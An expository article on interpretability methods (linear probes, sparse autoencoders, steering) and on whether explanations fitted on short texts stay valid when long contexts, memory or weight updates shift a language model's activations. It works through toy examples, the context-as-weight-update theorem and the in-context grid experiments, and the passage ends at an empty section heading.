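# How language models' internal representations change during use, and whether explanations of them stay valid

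## How researchers explain a model's internal activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It computes the prediction through dozens of layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make sense of those numbers, for instance by finding where in them a model encodes whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use such findings to detect unwanted behaviour, and perhaps correct it, without relying on what the model writes. They have developed their explanations mostly on short texts, but models now process very long ones, and it is far from clear that the explanations hold for those.

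### From a token to a prediction

Before a model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector (a list of numbers), in a table. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 entries.

Take the sentence "They fished from the bank" and follow its last word, assuming for simplicity that every word is one token. The embedding of "bank" enters the first layer of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all present language models. Each layer has two parts. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For "bank" it computes a weight for every token up to and including "bank" itself, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the vector for "bank". Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a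 small network that works on the vector for "bank" alone and adds its own output. Writing h for the vector, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

h ← h + attention(h, vectors of the earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention and the MLP only add to the vector, so it is a running total that passes through the whole network. Researchers call it the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is called an activation, as are the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the 32nd in Llama-3.1-8B, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the new token.

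The last token of "They borrowed from the bank" has the same embedding and position as the last token of "They fished from the bank." But attention mixes in information from "borrowed" in one sentence and from "fished" in the other, so the token's activations differ from that point on. By the middle layers they are quite different, one suited to a lender and the other to a river. Attention is meant to do this, so finding that a token's activation depends on the context (all the text the model has before it when it produces the next token) is neither a discovery nor a threat to interpretability.

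A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "The bank where they fished" the activation of "bank" is not affected by "fished". For the same reason, the activations for an early message don't change as the conversation continues. Only later tokens, including those of a question the user repeats, have activations that can reflect everything said since.

Attention also lets a model adapt to a task or a meaning that the context supplies, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →", a model will typically continue with "pain", the French word for bread, although the prompt doesn't mention French. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in the tables and matrices described above, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so whatever the model picked up from the two examples exists only in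 its activations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found traces of such tasks in activations.

### Probes, dictionaries and steering

Most attempts to read activations start from an old observation about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender had its own direction. A linear direction is a line in activation space along which a concept appears to vary, and much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that larger concepts, including factuality, have one too. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Lampinen and colleagues summarize, argue that the statistics of text can be enough to produce such directions. True statements tend to occur near other true statements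 and false ones near other false ones, so a model presumably predicts text better if it encodes which sort it is processing.

A linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations, is the easiest way to look for such a direction. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind built theirs from yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. The rewriting keeps "Yes" from being the factual answer more often than "No", so a classifier can't do well just by telling the two words apart. The researchers then gave each question to Gemma 3, an open Google model (mainly the version with 27 billion weights), once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token after every layer. Supplying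 both answers shows how the model represents even an answer it would never give on its own.

The result is a pile of activations with labels, factual or not. On 90% of the data they fitted a logistic regression, which looks for a vector w and a number b such that the score

w·h + b

comes out positive for factual answers and negative for the rest. (The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products.) Suppose activations had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. An activation of (1.2, 0.4) then scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 82% that the answer is factual. The remaining 10% of the data served as a test. If the probe does well on questions that played no part in the fitting, w becomes a candidate for "the factuality direction".

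A probe can only find concepts for which somebody has prepared labels. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without them. The idea behind it is that a model encodes many more concepts than an activation has entries, so that no single entry corresponds to a single concept, but that only a few of those concepts are present at any one token. If so, it should be possible to learn a large dictionary of directions and to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few of them. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

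f = ReLU(E·h + e)

ĥ = D·f + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry per feature, and it is much longer than h. Each column of D is a direction, and the corresponding entry of f is the amount of it that goes into ĥ, the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to make this sum small:

(distance between h and ĥ) + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

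The distance term trains the network to reproduce the activation h. The sparsity penalty adds to the loss for every active feature, and the constant λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a network with more features than h has entries could copy h perfectly while revealing nothing about it. With the penalty, the network must reconstruct each token's activation from a few well-chosen directions. A person or another language model then reads the texts where a feature is most active and writes a short description of it.

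For their own dictionaries, He and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the K most active features and sets the others to zero. They trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes (about 32,000 and 128,000 features) at each of four places in all 32 layers. One of their quality checks was explained variance, 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖²/‖h‖², which equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Another replaces h with its reconstruction ĥ while the model runs and measures how much worse the next-token predictions become.

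Probes and dictionaries leave the model's behaviour alone. Steering changes it: the researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and, while the model is running, replaces h with

h + α·v

The direction can be a probe's w, a column of D, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. If pushing activations along the supposed factuality direction makes the answers more accurate, the direction probably helps produce them. A probe alone can't show this, because it would be just as accurate using a direction that correlates with factual answers but has no effect on anything. Steering is therefore better evidence, though researchers still choose v and α by testing them on a particular set of prompts.

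### The texts behind an explanation

Interpretability tools typically produce explanations such as "This direction stands for factuality." The evidence for this one is that, on a certain set of questions given to the model with no other context, activations for factual answers scored higher along that direction than activations for false ones. Applying the explanation to other texts is an inference, since nobody tested it on them.

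The calculation doesn't establish that a direction represents what its label says. Logistic regression returns some direction w that separates the activations it received, and any property that correlates with truth in the sample could produce that separation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that, because developers train chat models to answer factually, a probe might pick up "the answer that is right to give here", which matches the factual answer until somebody asks the model for false ones. They added examples of this situation to the training data of their later probes. A dictionary also depends on its sample, because the training texts determine which directions it contains and the texts a person reads determine what each direction is called.

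This matters because the samples are often shorter than the texts that models process in use. The question about sound in a vacuum is roughly ten tokens long, and even the later probes were trained on nothing longer than such a question after a short scripted exchange. He and colleagues cut every document to 1,024 tokens, two or three pages of print. Their documents were also web pages, code, papers and similar texts, and their model was the base version of Llama, which hasn't been trained to be a chat assistant. They did later test the dictionaries on longer texts and on a chat version.

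Using short samples is defensible as experimental design. Activations from one document tend to resemble each other, so He and colleagues shuffle activations from many documents together. For a fixed amount of computing, many short excerpts presumably give a more varied sample than a few long ones. Single questions are also easy to label and control. Problems arise only when somebody applies the results to a different kind of text.

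### What models process in use

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, from November 2026, gives the same figure for that model, and OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages, so a 1-million-token window holds about 2,500 pages. That window is nearly a thousand times as long as the excerpts used to train the Llama Scope dictionaries.

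As Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, every message and reply in a conversation stays in the context, so a model answering a user's fiftieth question also has the previous 49 exchanges before it. Many chats end after a few messages, without reaching the context window's limit. When a chat on a paid Claude plan approaches the limit and the user has code execution switched on, the system summarizes the earlier messages to make room, and in most cases the conversation can then continue indefinitely. From that point, part of the context is a summary that the model itself wrote.

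Agents produce much longer contexts than chats do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and the results of each step are added to its context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, in the company's own testing, the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Work on that scale doesn't fit even in a context of a million tokens, which is one reason developers have added memory.

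Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version in which Claude asks to write or open a file, the developer's application carries out the request, and the content comes back as text in the context. An automatic instruction tells the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a similar feature in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model carries notes from one context window to the next, and the earlier windows remain searchable. This was an experimental option at launch in September 2026, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

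Ordinary chat products have memory too. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory is on by default for individual plans, and that Claude saves topics as a user chats and carries them into new conversations. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even a one-line question in a new chat may therefore reach the model along with a lot of other text. Researchers fit many probes on bare questions with no other context, a condition that may be getting rare outside the laboratory.

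All of these products store memory as text outside the model. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this external memory and distinguish it from internal memory, which is stored in the weights or in the model's running state. The difference matters for interpretability because a note in a file can affect activations only by entering the context, where attention treats it like any other text, whereas an update to the weights changes how the model computes activations, even for the same text.

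Lampinen and colleagues found factuality directions that reverse, for some questions, within one conversation, which already gives some reason for concern about the milder case. Which explanations fitted on short texts remain true when a long context, a stored memory or an update to the weights changes a model's activations? When an explanation fails, can researchers repair it by refitting the same tool on the new activations, or has the concept taken a form that the tool cannot describe?

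## What can change while the weights stay fixed

Whether researchers can repair a failed explanation by refitting it depends on why it failed. Even if a model's weights have not changed since researchers fitted a probe, a long context can shift the model's activations into a new region or reverse which side of the probe's boundary true answers fall on. A new threshold is enough to correct for some of these changes, but others require new labelled data. In the worst case, the activations no longer contain the information the probe was meant to detect.

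### Stationary and non-stationary activations

Statisticians call a sequence of random quantities X(1), X(2), X(3), … stationary if its statistics don't depend on position in the sequence. Precisely, this means that for any positions t₁, …, tₙ and any shift s, the quantities X(t₁ + s), …, X(tₙ + s) have the same joint distribution as X(t₁), …, X(tₙ). A weaker version that is easier to check requires only that the mean is the same at every position and that the covariance of two entries depends only on how far apart they are. Rolls of a die form a stationary sequence, even though each roll may differ from the last. Daily temperatures in the northern hemisphere from January to July are not stationary, because their average rises.

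Applying this to a language model requires a source of randomness. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text, so the randomness has to come from the choice of text. If we draw 10,000 texts and record the activation at token 10 of each, we get a cloud of 10,000 points. Recording the activation at token 5,000 of each text gives another cloud. If activations were stationary, the two clouds would coincide apart from sampling noise, and the activations at tokens 10 and 12 would be related in the same way as those at tokens 5,000 and 5,002. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that real activations are not stationary by comparing them with an artificial stationary sequence. The two activations of "bank", one for a lender and one for a river, don't show whether activations are stationary, because both sentences belong to the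 population of texts and a stationary sequence can vary by any amount from one draw to the next.

An explanation also involves a concept. Let c be a label for it, such as whether the answer at some token is true. What matters for a probe is then how activations and labels occur together, and that splits into two factors:

p(h, c) = p(h) · p(c | h)

The factor p(h) describes how often each activation occurs, and p(c | h) describes how likely each label is given the activation. Here, non-stationarity means a change in either factor across positions, contexts or time. Suppose users start asking easier questions, so that 90% of a model's answers are true instead of 50%. The activations typical of true answers become more common, which changes p(h), but each activation still goes with the same label, so an accurate probe stays accurate. If an activation that used to accompany true answers begins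 to accompany false ones, p(c | h) has changed and the probe may mislabel those answers.

Then there is the function that the model computes. Strictly speaking, this is a function F of the whole context, and it can't change while the weights stay fixed. But a user who has already supplied a context C and now types a question x is dealing with

f_C(x) = F(C, x)

and this function depends on C. After the prompt "sea → mer, dog → chien", the function from the next word to its continuation is roughly translation into French. After a list of synonyms it is something else. An actual update to the weights, as in some forms of continual learning, replaces F itself.

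Activations can change without much effect on the accuracy of probes trained on them. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on settings such as how many prompts the hardware processes together, so the same text can produce slightly different activations on different runs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports the effect on 768 probes, each trained under one setting and tested under others. On prompt tokens, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. On tokens that the models generated, it changed in 74% of the comparisons, by up to 2.35 points, and it changed more where more of the generated text differed. Where the tokens matched, the probes' classifications changed in only 0.12 to 0.15% of cases. Rounding therefore altered the activations but left their relation to the concept nearly intact. The larger effects came when rounding changed which token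 the model chose, because the model was then processing a different text.

### One probe, four outcomes

Long contexts can do more than rounding does. Take a model whose activations have only two entries. On short texts, every true answer has the activation (1, 0) and every false one (−1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them scores of +1 and −1, has its threshold at 0, and makes no mistakes. Now somebody applies it to answers in long conversations, half of which are true. Here are four things that the long context may have done:

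| Case | True answers | False answers | Old probe | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) added 3 to both | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | rates every answer true | a new threshold |
| (b) moved the difference to another axis | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | gives every answer a score of 0 | refitting |
| (c) swapped the signs | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | is wrong about every answer | reversing the probe, if anybody notices |
| (d) removed the difference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | gives every answer a score of 0 | none |

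In case (a), the logistic function turns the score of 2 into a probability of 88%, so the probe rates false answers as very likely true. That looks terrible, but true answers still score higher than false ones by the same margin as before, and a threshold of 3 restores perfect accuracy. Finding it doesn't even take labels in this example, because 3 is the average score. (With noise, and unequal numbers of true and false answers, the average is a worse guide.)

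When the difference has moved to another axis, as in (b), no threshold separates the two kinds of answer, because w·h is the same for both. Refitting the probe on labelled answers from long conversations gives w = (0, 1), and the probe works again. Without labels, a researcher could see that the activations form two clusters, but not which one contains the true answers.

Case (c), a swap of signs, is the worst of the four. Half of the scores are +1 and half are −1, exactly as on short texts, so p(h) is unchanged and inspecting the scores or activations can't reveal the problem. With labels, the problem is easy to fix, at least if the signs swap in every long conversation.

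The problem is less trivial if true and false answers swap positions only in some contexts, such as role-play. Suppose the second entry of the activation is 1 in role-play and 0 otherwise. True answers then sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and false ones at (−1, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't classify all the answers correctly, even after refitting. A small nonlinear classifier could, because the activation still contains the information needed to tell them apart.

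In case (d) it doesn't, so any classifier receives the same input for both kinds of answer and can only guess. Another layer or token might still carry the difference, though, and a model that keeps answering correctly must be getting the information from somewhere. The old probe alone can't distinguish (d) from (b), since it outputs 0 in both. A failed linear refit doesn't prove that the information is gone either, as the role-play example shows.

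### A sceptical argument

A sceptic about interpretability can turn these possibilities into an argument:

1. Researchers fit an explanation on a sample of contexts.
2. In deployment, the model processes contexts that lie outside the sample.
3. Activations in those contexts differ in ways on which the explanation depends.
4. The user of the explanation cannot tell when this has happened.

Therefore the user has no good reason to rely on the explanation in deployment.

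The first two premises are true of many probes and dictionaries, including those that He and colleagues trained on short excerpts.

Most of the disagreement should be about the third premise. A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives it some support. The theorem concerns an explanation that approximates a model well on the texts used to build it but is wrong about some kind of text that is rare among them. A modest shift towards that kind of text exposes the error, even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose an explanation is wrong about all role-play and right about everything else. If role-play makes up 1% of the texts used to build the explanation but 30% of real use, the error rate rises from 1% to 30%.

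However, the proof constructs an unfavourable set of texts, which users won't necessarily produce. Researchers need to measure, for each explanation and each kind of context, whether activations differ in a way that harms the explanation. Rounding changes activations but does almost no harm, whereas the reversal of factuality directions that Lampinen and colleagues saw within a conversation is harmful.

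The fourth premise is too strong as it stands. A user who keeps a record of the scores from the original sample would notice if they all rose by 3 or all collapsed to 0. This check is very easy to run, but it would probably raise false alarms constantly, because long contexts also change activations in harmless ways. It would also miss a swap of signs, which is the case where the user most needs it. Detecting a swap requires answers whose truth is known independently. It might be possible to insert some test questions into long conversations, but if the signs swap only for some questions, the test questions have to be of the kind affected.

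*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, recommends treating an explanation as a scientific hypothesis that should predict when a model will generalize, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. It argues that validating an explanation on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. This seems right, and it makes the sceptic's conclusion much weaker. The argument as a whole gives reason to doubt explanations that nobody has tested on new data, but it doesn't show that such tests must fail.

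### The objection that a frozen model is one function

Some researchers will feel that these concerns don't apply to their work, because they aim to reconstruct the model's computation, and a frozen model computes one fixed function F. A complete account of how F works would cover every context, long or short. On this view, only statistical summaries, such as probes, might stop being valid as the context changes.

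This is logically correct. The weights of any open model, together with the arithmetic of a transformer, already give a complete account of the model that holds for any context. But nobody can read several billion numbers, so an account that people can use has to leave things out. If researchers keep whatever mattered on a sample of texts, the account again depends on that sample.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on models small enough to study closely. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets. They were almost perfect on unfamiliar bracket structures and got about 75% right when the nesting was deeper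 than in training.

The researchers then simplified the second attention layer. Attention weights each earlier token by comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from the earlier one. Using 1,000 training sequences, they found the few dimensions along which these vectors vary most and discarded the rest. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original kept working but the simplified model deviated considerably. An interpretability researcher who tested only familiar structures might well have concluded that those four dimensions were the mechanism. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster failed in a similar way.

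Another simplification used no data at all. It put all of the attention on the single highest-scoring token, where the real model spreads it over several. This matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. Anyone who relied on the tidier description would have overestimated the model. (The idea for it also came from observing how trained models behave, so it wasn't quite free of data.)

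So the objection is partly right, because the simplification that didn't depend on a sample was faithful over a wider range, though not everywhere. These were toy models, and the gap may well be a different size in large ones. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, mostly for predictions that depend on using one particular feature precisely. The simplified models were more faithful where many local clues contribute to a prediction.

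The objection has another weakness when contexts are long. An account of F must describe what the model does with C and x together, and C may be very long. "The model translates the next word into French" describes f_C for one C. A user of the explanation needs to predict f_C for contexts that nobody has seen yet, which is much harder.

### A context as a change of weights

One result about f_C holds for every context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context acts on a transformer layer exactly as if it had changed the layer's weights. The proof of the simplest version takes a few lines of algebra.

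Consider one layer, or block, with attention followed by an MLP, and leave out the running total to which both normally add. Let a be the output of attention for some token when the model sees that token alone, and a_C the output for the same token when the context C comes before it. The first thing the MLP does is multiply its input by a matrix W. With the context it computes W·a_C, and without it W·a. Now remove the context and ask which change to the matrix would make up for the loss:

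(W + ΔW)·a = W·a_C

Subtracting W·a from both sides leaves

ΔW·a = W·(a_C − a)

Try a matrix of the form u·aᵀ, where u is a column vector and aᵀ is a written as a row. Multiplying it by a gives u·(aᵀa), and aᵀa is the squared length ‖a‖². The equation therefore holds if u = W·(a_C − a)/‖a‖², which means

ΔW = W·(a_C − a)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Everything in the MLP after this first multiplication receives the same numbers as before, so the layer's output is also the same. The formula works whenever a isn't zero. All columns of ΔW are multiples of the vector u, so the matrix has rank one. ΔW is also the smallest change that satisfies the equation, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Any other solution equals ΔW plus a matrix that sends a to zero, and adding that matrix increases the sum.

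As a check, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). The difference a_C − a is (0, 1) and ‖a‖² is 1, so ΔW is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W + ΔW by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which equals W a_C. Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (0, 1), the same as W alone would give. In general, ΔW has no effect on vectors at right angles to a.

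That last property also reveals a limitation. Suppose that a second token has a = (0, 1), and that the same context turns it into (1, 1) as well. The ΔW from the first token leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second token needs its own update, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). In two dimensions, the sum of the two updates happens to work for both tokens. But these two tokens determine every entry of the matrix, so a third token will generally come out wrong.

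A real transformer layer adds to a running total and rescales its vectors, and the theorem still holds with both. Dherin and colleagues account for the running total with a second update, this time to a vector, which resembles a steering vector. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the outputs with the context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to every token position and to a more realistic arrangement of the rescaling steps, but it too reports tests only on small regression models.

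*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier proof to language models that people use. Many recent models lack the vector that absorbed the running total in that proof. For Gemma, the researchers put that part of the context's effect into a set of scaling factors instead, and they found similar solutions for Llama, Falcon, Mistral and models that send each token to a few of many "expert" MLPs. They then asked the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, and gave a second copy altered weights instead of the prompt. At full numerical precision, both copies chose the same token at every step. At the lower precision common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them after the researchers switched to a more numerically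 stable form of the weight update.

The model never computes or stores a weight update ΔW, so a prompt "reprograms" the model only in the sense that f_C depends on C. In the Mars experiment, the researchers recomputed the altered weights for every token, which required first running the original model with the full context and recording its activations. Because the method takes the context's effect as its input, it can't predict what that effect will be. Nothing remains of the update when the conversation ends, whereas a real change to the weights would affect every later conversation with any user.

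The equivalence isn't evidence of learning either, because it holds for any context, including gibberish, and for an untrained model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one by one produces a series of updates with the form of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, but as they note, any series of additive updates can take this form. The more interesting evidence comes from their experiments on regression tasks, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those from actually training the MLP on the same examples.

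The theorem's account of what context does is complete and follows from the architecture, so no deployment can falsify it. But the theorem doesn't limit the size or direction of a_C − a, so in the dispute about frozen models it is compatible with all four cases in the table.

### Which claims need which evidence

If exact results of this kind don't settle what happens to a factuality direction in a long conversation, we need experiments, and the type of experiment limits what we can conclude. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence for one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests.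 They treat generalization separately, as transportability.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: refusal is decodable from this layer | A probe that predicts refusal on held-out prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention: changing this direction changes how often the model refuses | An experiment that edits activations and measures the outputs | Whether other parts of the model could produce the same effect |
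| Counterfactual: with this edit, the model would have refused this particular prompt | A causal model of the computation that specifies what stays the same | Whether the same edit would work on any other prompt |
| Generalization: the finding also holds in long conversations | Tests in long conversations, or a justified argument that the differences don't matter | Contexts beyond those that the tests or the argument cover |

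Detecting a property in a model's representations does not show that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues recount that a linear probe on BERT, an early language model from Google, can identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. But similar probes can also learn labels that researchers assigned at random. Other experiments found no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much the model's predictions depend on it.

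A claim on any of the three rungs can hold for short prompts and fail for long ones, so generalization isn't a fourth rung above them. Steering is better evidence than probing that a direction affects the model's answers, but a steering experiment on short prompts doesn't test what the direction does after 50 messages. If the signs have swapped by then, the same vector might push the model towards false answers. For a claim about long conversations, a modest probing study that uses them may be better evidence than an impressive intervention on short prompts.

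Published claims are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half (53.5%, or 47% under a more lenient reading) could be read as stronger than the method behind them allows. A typical example is saying "the model encodes X" based on a probe. The seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately with one another, and the researchers stress that loose wording doesn't make a finding false. But readers can't rely on an abstract's wording to tell whether a direction will stay valid over a long context.

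Joshi and colleagues also emphasize that if two concepts always vary together in a sample, no amount of data from that sample can tell them apart. In case (c), a probe's scores for true and false answers can therefore swap signs even though the representation of truth hasn't changed. Suppose that the first entry of an activation encodes whether an answer is true (1 or −1), and the second, more strongly, whether it is the right answer to give here (2 or −2). On ordinary questions the two coincide, so true answers sit at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). Logistic regression then finds a direction proportional to (1, 2), with scores of 5 and −5. If a user then sets up a game in which the model must give false answers, a true answer moves to (1, −2) and scores −3, and a false one moves to (−1, 2) and scores 3.

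The first entry still means what it did before. The probe was mostly measuring something else, so someone who saw only its scores would think the representation of truth had reversed. Refitting the probe on ordinary questions and games together gives the direction (1, 0), which is right in both. Refitting it on a larger set of ordinary questions alone would have given (1, 2) again.

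## Familiar words given a new arrangement by the context

In the game with false answers, the probe went wrong but the representation of truth did not change. In contrast, *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", describes an experiment in which the context seems to rearrange the concepts themselves. The researchers gave a language model a long list of everyday words whose order followed a hidden map, and the model's activations for those words came to resemble the map. Other researchers replied that a simple copying mechanism would produce the same resemblance as a side effect.

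The dispute affects whether an explanation can be reused. If a thousand words of context can give "apple" a new meaning inside the model, a direction that encoded "fruit" on short texts may encode something else by the end of that context. If the new arrangement comes from copying, the direction may well still encode "fruit".

### Random walks on a hidden grid

The researchers placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and recorded the words in order to produce a text like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, received only this text, with no instructions or mention of a grid. When the researchers arranged words on a ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of taking a walk.

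Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to the current word's neighbours, since any of them is a valid continuation. Words on this grid have three neighbours on average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 19%.

To see how the model represented the words, the researchers took the last 50 tokens of the context and averaged the activations at one layer separately for each word. This gave 16 vectors with 4,096 entries each, which is too many dimensions to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture.

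Early in the context, the plot showed no trace of the grid. After enough tokens, words that were neighbours on the grid were close together at layer 26, and the plot looked like the grid, slightly squeezed at the edges. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits, but at layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as the context had arranged them. The plots were similar for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller Llama model and two Gemma 2 models.

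Because such plots can mislead, Park and colleagues also computed a number, the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. The vector h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. Every pair of neighbours counts twice, once in each order. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. For example, if three words lie in a row on the map, apple–car–bird, and their activations are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2·(1 + 1) = 4. If "car" and "bird" swap values, it rises to 2·(4 + 1) = 10.

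The energy would also fall to zero if all words had the same activation, but then the plots would show a single point. Rescaling the activations to rule this out gave similar but noisier results.

As the context grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first arranges its representations to match the map, which then allows it to predict well. The timing is weak evidence for this, because many things inside a model change over the first few hundred tokens, and one could change before accuracy rises without causing the rise.

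They did consider a simpler explanation, which they call memorization: the model might just repeat neighbours that it has already seen. If each token were a random choice among n words, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in l tokens would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a ring of 50 words and 100 tokens, that is 87%. Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve, or a similar one that requires two appearances. It rose slowly at first and then suddenly faster. But the curves describe a perfect copier that needs only one or two examples. A real copying mechanism may need many examples of a pair before it works reliably, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reused the task in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, and treat such curves only as marking when copying becomes possible.

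### Weekdays in the wrong order

The words on the grid were largely unrelated, but the days of the week are related, and earlier research had found that language models arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days around a new ring and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it, so the context contradicted an arrangement the model already had.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, which were also the components where the energy fell. The model's predictions changed much more. They followed the calendar at first, but that tendency weakened quickly, and with enough examples the model mostly predicted neighbours on the new ring.

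The new arrangement existed alongside the old one. Someone who had found the calendar circle on short texts could still find it here, and would be right that the model's activations represent the order of the days. But anyone who used the circle to predict the model's next word would now get it wrong.

### A circuit that copies pairs

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model doesn't need a map to do this task. The argument concerns attention heads, which work in parallel in the attention part of each layer, each with its own weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

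An induction circuit predicts that B will follow A if B followed A earlier in the text. It combines two kinds of attention head. Suppose that "apple bird" occurs early in the text. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the previous token and adds information about "apple" to the activation, which now encodes something like "bird, preceded by apple". When "apple" appears again hundreds of tokens later, an induction head attends to the earlier "bird" because it is marked "preceded by apple", and raises the score of "bird" as the next word. On a random walk, consecutive words are always neighbours, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer.

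To find the heads involved, Arditi gave Llama random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how much they attended to the places that each role requires. Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero (an ablation) while the model processed walks of 1,400 tokens on the 4-by-4 grid:

| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
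| 32 random heads of other kinds | about 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 60% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% |

Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still improved with more context, whereas it stopped improving without the previous-token heads. The picture of the grid kept its order after 32 induction heads were removed, but lost it after the 32 previous-token heads were removed.

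This is strong evidence that the models succeed mostly by copying. The model with no strong induction heads still had the map but scored only 40%. Copying pairs is also a mechanism researchers already knew about, and it would work without a map. However, the ablations alone can't rule out that the induction heads are the ones that read the map.

### How mixing produces a map

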